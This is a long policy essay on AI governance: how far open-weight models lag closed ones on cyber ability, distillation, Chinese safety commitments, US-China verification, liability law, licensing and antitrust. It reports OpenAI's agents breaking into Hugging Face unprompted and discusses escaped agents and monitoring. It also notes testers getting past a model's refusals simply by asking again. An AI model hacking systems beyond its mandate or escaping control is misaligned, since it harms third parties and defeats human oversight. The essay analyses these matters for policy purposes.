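*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

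Other estimates use different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Two more estimates cover only cyberattacks: Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute.

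| Ability | Date of estimate | How far open-weight models lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyberattacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyberattacks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost 7 months older. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. In December it reported that the gap had broadly held since July, although open models had become more dangerous. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to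 Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

These figures could understate the American lead, because they leave out models that companies keep for internal use. They could also overstate how long it takes others to gain a dangerous ability. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, the cheaper stages that follow pretraining. Even so, it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. Other people with GLM-5.2's weights, enough computing power and the right skills could attempt similar post-training.

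A three-month lead is short, but whether precautions would eliminate it depends on the kind of precaution. If extra testing delayed each American model's release by 30 days, a 93-day lead would shrink to 63 days and stay there. Slower progress, however, would keep shrinking the lead. If American progress slowed by 10% and Chinese progress did not, the lead would last about two and a half years, or about a year if the slowdown were 25%. Protecting model weights from theft helps preserve the lead, since a thief could close the gap immediately.

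The first claim is therefore a weak objection to security, safety reports and a few weeks of testing, but a much stronger one to a long slowdown by one country.

### What the gap buys

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Suppose companies fix 30% of their remaining vulnerable systems each month. A seven-month gap would leave 8% still vulnerable, while a four-month gap would leave 24%, three times as many.

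The time gained through the leaders' restraint helps only if defenders can use it. If a developer keeps a model entirely to itself, defenders can't use the model to protect software, so OpenAI's plan to give them early access to Astra's cyber functions matters as much as its limits on everyone else.

A few months would help much less against biological weapons. Developing a vaccine and stocking hospitals usually takes longer than patching a browser, and AISI warns that its cyber results don't extend to other abilities. For loss of control, careful leaders can help by studying new kinds of misbehaviour, which are likely to appear first in the most capable models, and warning others. But followers may later run equally capable models without the same monitoring.

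A norm that only the leaders follow can delay misuse by about as long as others take to catch up. To prevent it for longer, makers of open-weight models would have to test for dangerous abilities before publication and withhold the weights of any model whose safeguards depend on controlling access. One company that publishes anyway is enough to defeat such a norm, whether it is in China, France or the United States.

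### How distillation changes the sum

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

Distillation helps followers to catch up, but it also makes them depend on the leader. Let *G* be the gap in months, *D* the leader's delay, and *c* the share of that delay that passes on to followers because they have less to copy. The new gap is

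*G* − (1 − *c*) × *D*.

A leader that is four months ahead and delays for two months keeps a two-month lead if followers make all their own progress (*c* = 0). It keeps a three-month lead if half the delay passes on to followers, and the full four months if they can't advance without it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *c*, yet much of the argument depends on it. If Chinese companies mainly copy American models, as some people say, then slowing America should slow China too. The essay *America First* asks on similar grounds whether the United States could control the pace of AI alone, since the case for coordinating with China assumes that China would otherwise overtake it.

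Developers who copy a model's abilities do not necessarily copy its safeguards. In July, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for the lag, and adds that Kimi helped with attacks without refusing. American models often refuse such requests, which may leave fewer useful answers to copy. If so, refusals protect people both by denying help to the user and by limiting the abilities other developers can copy.

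### What happens when everyone uses the cheap model?

Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for much ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Fireworks, which runs open models for other businesses, alone handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

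This makes the leaders more likely to lose business by being careful, because a customer who dislikes delays or interruptions can switch to a cheaper service. It also means a Chinese developer's decisions about safeguards directly affect American businesses. But companies like Fireworks could adopt norms of their own, such as monitoring for attacks and banning abusive customers. That would not stop a criminal who runs the model privately, but it would cover users who prefer to rent access.

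Low prices help attackers as well. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Hugging Face's response to a break-in by OpenAI's agents is a good example for defenders of open models. The company investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because the safeguards on American models had stopped them from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI disagrees in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, pointing out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case is a strong argument for giving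 victims trusted access to closed models, but a weaker one for giving every attacker the same tool.

### What have Chinese developers and authorities promised?

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find flaws, protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and can't do, and support safety research.

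Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that some of the wording in the Chinese companies' commitments was identical to that of the Seoul commitments, which most of these companies had not signed. The Chinese text also has a line on safety measures for open-source projects. Unlike the Seoul text, it doesn't focus on red lines or what a company must do when it reaches one, so a signer could find that a model is extremely dangerous and still release it without clearly breaking its word.

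These promises are harder to dismiss because an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry led the effort. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A voluntary commitment in China may therefore be closer to becoming law than one in the United States.

Chinese companies have been slower to publish frameworks. MLex (2025) reported that more of them had joined the Seoul commitments just before the Paris summit. But by the end of 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published its promised framework. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, however, published one together in July 2025.

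China already has binding rules on AI, though they mainly address other dangers. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators have had to register them with the government, and 302 had been registered by the end of 2024. The newsletter AI Safety in China says the process resembles licensing and tests for forbidden content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A model could pass these tests and still be able to plan a cyberattack, but the authorities could add tests for that ability to the existing process.

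China has a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* discusses whether the association reflects a serious national commitment or is mostly talk. If an unwelcome test result delayed a Chinese model, that would be a good sign that the commitment is serious.

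### What do they do in practice?

The nearest thing to such a case came from a company. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Z.ai admitted it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

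Z.ai recognized the norm and followed part of it, giving up two weeks to stage this release. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, and that after the two weeks it published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organizations to register before using their most capable cyber functions. The delay was also far shorter than the months that defenders gain from the gap.

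Tests by outsiders gave less favourable results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks in its December assessment. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the three Chinese companies scored far below the top three, but so did xAI and France's Mistral, so nationality explains only part of the difference.

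Chinese developers have promised several of the same practices, and one briefly delayed a release, so the claim that they would simply ignore the norms is too strong. The evidence does support a narrower worry that they will publish weights American developers in the same position would keep on their own servers.

### Would a Chinese lead be more dangerous than haste?

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, *e* measures how bad a rival's success would be, from 0 (no worse than one's own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Suppose that by slowing down alone a country lowers the chance of disaster by *r*, and raises the chance that its rival succeeds by *q*. In that model, slowing down is worthwhile if

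*r* > *q* × *e*.

If slowing cuts the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points but makes a rival's success 10 points likelier, it is worthwhile only if that success would be less than half as bad as the disaster (*e* < 0.5). Someone with Andreessen's view of China would consider the two almost equally bad (*e* near 1) and refuse to slow. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape everyone's control would expect slowing to reduce the risk more (a larger *r*) and might agree to it.

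Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model isn't obviously enough to defeat a country with more factories, engineers and electricity. And he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant.

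Both sides should accept that a lead can make the world safer by giving the leader time to take precautions without falling behind, whereas a company in a close race has to cut corners. This is a good reason to want a lead, but a country gets the benefit only if it uses some of its lead this way.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Little else followed until Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, when the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater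 Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an American operation and retaliate. A quick call over the channel could prevent that, but only if Beijing believed the caller, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The caller would need to back up the story, for example with the agents' logs or a way to shut them down.

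Crisis calls between governments also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Officials could reduce the risk of an unanswered call by agreeing in advance what counts as an incident and how soon each side must respond.

A hotline doesn't require any developer to be careful, but it may encourage care indirectly, because a government that has to explain an escaped agent to its main rival will want to know what its own companies are testing. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs and reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

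### Amodei's ladder of agreements

In his September essay Amodei ranked possible agreements with China from the most feasible to the hardest. ABC News lists a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, possibly through a global standards body, and finally a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Each would need a different kind of verification:

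| Agreement | What each side would need to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Whether released models help with forbidden tasks | Secret use by a government |
| Joint testing before release | The results, and that the released model is the one tested | Showing an unreleased model to a rival |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Computing power, and how companies use AI in their own research | No agreed measure of speed, and hidden work |

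The ban is the easiest to agree on because neither government wants terrorists to have a pathogen. It is also partly self-enforcing, since a country protects its own people by making its models refuse requests for help with making one. Outsiders can test any open-weight model, but they can't easily check a government's own laboratories. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme.

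For joint testing, a developer could give inspectors a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. Anyone could then check that an open-weight model was the one the inspectors had tested, but checking a closed model would require a visit to the company's servers.

Amodei supports the speed limit by comparing it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage. That holds if both sides slow down, but a side that slows down alone loses ground every month.

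The missile treaties worked partly because negotiators chose to limit things they could count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could see. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* argues that AI fits badly with treaties of this kind, which constrain capabilities that states can define and monitor. The nearest equivalent to a launcher is probably a large data centre. If one of a country's 100 largest data centres hid a forbidden training run, inspectors who visited ten of them at random would have a 10% chance of visiting that one. If 20 centres took part in the run, the inspectors would have a 90% chance of visiting at least one. Inspections are therefore better at catching large violations than small ones. They would also miss a research team that had found a way to do twice as much with the same chips.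 Embedded evaluators might notice that, if China and the United States each let in evaluators whom the other trusted.

### Hold China back, hurry or negotiate?

People who want export controls as well as talks think America's main advantage is computing power. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Restricting sales of advanced chips to China serves that aim, and a larger lead would leave more time to be careful. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that the main American safety bills require little beyond disclosure and similar duties, so they affect the race much less than chips do. For example, if a country had five times its rival's computing power and used a tenth of it on safety, it would still have 4.5 times its rival's total for everything else.

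Cooperation is difficult because China has to trust a partner that is trying to hold it back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief behind the controls, that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins everything. Chinese observers also doubt the motives of American companies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic reportedly filed for its stock listing only days before it called for a pause in June. American sceptics have similar doubts about Chinese diplomacy. NIPP, an American defence think tank, reads China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to build a rival to Western institutions.

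People who see safety norms as a handicap worry that the demands will grow. A month of testing may do little harm, but testing can stretch to a year once officials fear blame for approving a bad model, and China's government could exempt its own companies whenever it liked. This is a reasonable objection to open-ended approval rules, but it doesn't apply to securing model weights, which makes it harder for China to catch up. The objection is also less persuasive because its best-known advocates profit from fewer rules.

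Supporters of a treaty want the United States and China to stop before anyone builds superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose international monitoring of even small clusters of advanced chips. Such a treaty would delay useful AI, give up the American lead and expose some secrets to inspectors. Its supporters accept these drawbacks because they think a race would probably kill everyone, whichever country won. A writer at AI Impacts asks what prevents the heads of the leading companies and China's leader from agreeing to a pause. A major obstacle is that neither side could yet tell whether the other had stopped.

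Governments can work on that problem before they agree on the pace of AI development. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to go further and cover both loss of control and pacing. Trial inspections at one data centre in each country would show whether inspectors could do their job without learning how to build a better model, and would not commit either country to slowing down.

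## When do the norms need the force of law?

A government can bind the companies on its own territory without a treaty. A legislature can turn a common practice into a statute, and a court can treat the practice as evidence of what a careful company does. Officials can also press companies to follow it without a new law.

### From published framework to legal duty

Until 2026, an American company could mostly ignore its own safety framework without breaking the law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt to change this because he found it too burdensome for developers, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). He then convened a group of experts, who outlined the approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own precautions, because they have most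 of the expertise, and officials check their claims.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies this approach to practices that leading developers had already adopted. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it prohibits them from making materially false statements about their compliance. The law firm Skadden notes that the act creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

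New York's legislature at first went further. Its RAISE Act of June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

The European Union combined a statute with a voluntary code. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how to fulfil them. Following the code is a recognized way to show compliance, and companies that refuse it must show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

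| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it | Write it, follow it and give it to the regulator |
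| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

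At the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026, California's $1 million fine equals roughly eight minutes of revenue, while a European fine of 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion.

California has taken the most visible action so far. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September during an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that Bonta accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. California could have sued over a public nuisance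 or a deceptive claim before SB 53 existed. A case about the Midas Project's complaint would test the new law better, since OpenAI allegedly failed to follow a framework it wrote itself.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked for a stricter law in August, although it had opposed the original act.

### Reasonable care and the tugboat radios

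Someone injured by a careless company can sue for negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty to take care, that it took less care than a reasonably careful person would have in the same position (the "standard of care"), and that this caused the harm. To judge how much care was reasonable, courts often look at what others in the industry do, which gives an industry's norms some legal force even if no legislature acts.

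However, a court can find a company negligent even if it followed its industry's common practice. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast. Neither had a working radio. Other tugs in the area heard a forecast of bad weather and took shelter, but these two went on, and a gale sank two of their barges. The trial judge found that nearly all such tugs carried radios. On appeal in 1932, Judge Learned Hand thought hardly any owners supplied them, but still held the tugs' owner liable. Common practice is usually reasonable, he wrote, but an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

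One company's published practice can raise the legal standard for its rivals, even if none of them copy it. Suppose a rival developer's AI agent escapes from a test and destroys a hospital's records. The hospital's lawyers could point to OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responding to alarms. If the developer replied that no other company did this, the *T.J. Hooper* decision would still let the court find the developer negligent.

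Hand later suggested a way to decide which precautions are reasonable. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving it out is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

If the precaution only reduces the probability, *P* should be the size of the reduction. Say a monitor costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an escape that would do $20 billion of damage from 2% to 1%. It prevents an average loss of $200 million a year, so a careful developer would install it. If the escape would do only $5 billion of damage, the average saving is $50 million a year and the developer could reasonably do without it. Judges rarely have figures this good, and nobody has reliable ones for AI.

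Developers might hope that courts will treat them more like doctors, whom many American courts have judged largely by the custom of their profession. That would give industry norms, including lax ones, much more weight in court. In a negligence case, an injured person can also cite a company's own safety policy as evidence that the company knew what care required, so cautious lawyers may advise the company to promise less.

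### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

In the first prominent case about an escaped AI, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on two California laws rather than on negligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). One forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. The other, in force since January, prevents a defendant who developed or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm".

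The second law removes one excuse, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, they argue that the company knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. If a court reads "knowingly" narrowly, a company that monitored its agents too little to know what they were doing would be in a better position than one that monitored them closely. A negligence claim avoids this problem because it depends on what OpenAI should have known, and the employees' earlier warnings about monitoring would be strong evidence of that.

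Plaintiffs suing OpenAI want the court to stop its agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

Some legislators want to make such suits easier. Wu (2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers. But lawsuits come after the harm, and no judgment can make a company pay more than it has, so they are better suited to deterring a break-in at a hospital than to deterring a catastrophe.

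### Licensing without a licensing law

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

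A licence is permission that a company needs before it can sell something. If officials can force a model off the market, few companies will refuse to show them the next one, so the arrangement works like a licence whatever the order calls it. A licensing statute would normally say which tests a model must pass, how long officials may take to decide, and how a company can appeal. Export-control law gives companies much less protection, because Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual court review.

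The risk of favouritism is serious. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of Defense when the Commerce Department acted, and an outsider who knew only of the withdrawal could not rule out a connection. In June, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block releases, but only over the four dangers in his testing plan and with protection against political favouritism or arbitrary decisions.

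Informal pressure is fast. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and the episode lasted 19 days. But it's a poor way to build a norm, which under Bicchieri's definition requires people to know that a rule exists and when it applies. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Other developers could learn from Anthropic's experience that releasing a strong model was risky, but not how to make a release acceptable.

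### Amodei's principles and the bills in Congress

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that federal legislation include five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside each company.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
5. The government paces the frontier of AI as a whole.

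The first three would make existing practices compulsory, while the others go well beyond any current norm. These include letting the government block risky training and making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a small version of the second measure.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with two further conditions. States should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeys the federal rules should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care.

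By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Norms it would make binding | Who would test the models | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Safety reports, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, in the July version | Independent organizations | Less prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
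| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Testing before release | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, embedded evaluators, and testing before internal use as well as release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

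The details of the July version of FRONTIER come from Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill and the only bipartisan one at present. They also note that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Formalizing it would be an improvement even for a company that dislikes licensing, if the statute set out criteria and a right of appeal.

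None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A June draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

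SAFE's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Eighteen months before December 2026, xAI had not released Grok 4 and SB 53 had not passed.

The bills may also never become law. House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the White House accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but to enact a bill they would need his signature or two-thirds of both houses.

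### May competitors agree to slow down?

Companies that agree to limit the pace of AI development before Congress acts may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts almost automatically rule against agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. If the leading developers agreed to release no stronger model for six months, a court might well treat that as a limit on output. Customers who sued successfully could recover three times what the delay cost them.

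Good intentions are a weak defence for competitors accused of breaking American antitrust law. An engineers' association once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that competitors may not justify such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Enforcers have particular reason to distrust agreements to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

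Antitrust law leaves plenty of room for norms because it punishes agreements rather than similar behaviour. Anthropic can decide on its own to delay a training run, and a rival that sees the delay can decide to match it. Companies can also lobby together for a law, and courts generally weigh the benefits of shared safety standards against any harm to competition. A public offer to pause if others do is riskier, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated some invitations to collude as illegal even when nobody accepted. That risk is a problem for a norm that depends on companies that will follow it only if others do, because they need to tell one another what they would do.

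Congress could provide the government support that Amodei asked for in September by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. The president can also sponsor voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used that power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate.

Others doubt that companies need a broad exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examines many forms of cooperation under EU law and suggests ways to design them to reduce conflict with competition rules. An exemption could also give a few dominant companies a lawful reason to meet and discuss how quickly to improve their products. This is a serious danger because outsiders would struggle to tell a pause for safety from one that protected profits.

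Exchanging incident reports or testing methods probably needs no antitrust exemption. A joint limit on training or releases probably does, unless the government imposes the limit itself. If a statute required every developer to wait 60 days before a release, they would not need an agreement with each other to do so.

### Capture, freezing and flight

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules, or influences the officials who enforce them, to its own advantage. David Sacks described Amodei's November plan this way, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A related worry is that expensive rules fall hardest on small competitors. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting companies below a revenue threshold from its heaviest duties.

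An industry can also capture a law by making it weak. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's leaked draft would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft applied only to dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Supporting a strict rule that every large developer must obey is harder to explain as self-interest than supporting a mild one that replaces stricter state laws.

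Regulatory capture may not require lobbying, because so few people understand the technology. The Carnegie report on how California should implement SB 53 had a writer who now works at Anthropic and an adviser who now works at OpenAI. They may have given excellent advice, but a regulator that hires from the same small group will find it hard to stay independent.

Another objection is that a law can lock in a practice before anyone knows whether it works. Anthropic (2026) admits in its own legislative framework that evaluating and governing frontier AI is a young discipline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal by OpenAI on similar grounds, calling it a sequence "with unstated prerequisites" that reads like a list of obligations. If a legislature required audits now, for example, auditors couldn't give comparable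 answers until they agreed on what to measure.

A commentary in Lawfare criticizes many bills for treating AI as a static technology. Numerical thresholds, for example, can become outdated as algorithms improve. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer could build an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and stay below the threshold. California officials must therefore recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Legislators can also put general duties in the statute and details in a code that experts revise, as the EU did.

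Companies might also move to avoid a law, and how easily they can do so depends on what triggers the law. The EU's duties apply to anyone who offers a model there, so a developer that moves its offices elsewhere must still comply unless it gives up its European customers. Rules about training and internal use are easier to avoid, since a company could train in one country and sell in another. A government could close that gap by requiring evidence of careful training before a model can be sold in its country.

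### When breaking the rule pays most

These objections are good reasons to write laws carefully, but informal norms, however well worded, fail when a company gains more by breaking them than it loses. Suppose that criticism and lost recruits cost a company $50 million whenever it skips a safety test. In a quiet month, skipping the test might gain it $20 million, so it runs the test. If a rival is about to launch and being first is worth $1 billion, it skips the test. The norm therefore fails in close races, when companies are most tempted to hurry.

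Adding California's $1 million fine would change neither decision. A $2 billion fine would make a difference if the company thought it was more than about 50% likely to be caught, because the expected fine plus the $50 million would then exceed the gain. A regulator who could keep the model off the market would also make a difference. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, joined other organizations in a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by the government. They wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

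The case for legal force is strongest for precautions that are expensive, hard for outsiders to see, and useless if one company skips them, such as protecting model weights or limiting automated research. It is weaker for practices that companies would follow anyway, such as fixing a model that annoys customers.

### Does a law strengthen a norm or replace it?

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports on ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late pickups at those centres roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt obliged to be punctual, and then began to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

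A small penalty can also strengthen a norm. Some Swiss cantons once fined people who didn't vote, but the fines were too small to matter financially. Patricia Funk found in *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007) that turnout still fell when cantons abolished them. The law had probably reminded people that voting was a duty.

A company might regard SB 53's $1 million fine as the price of a late report, or its staff might take a breach more seriously because it is illegal. The law already seems to have changed how companies defend themselves. Nolan and Forlini reported that OpenAI appealed to the law in its reply to the Midas Project's complaint. Whether OpenAI complied with the law is a separate question from whether it had been as careful as it had promised.

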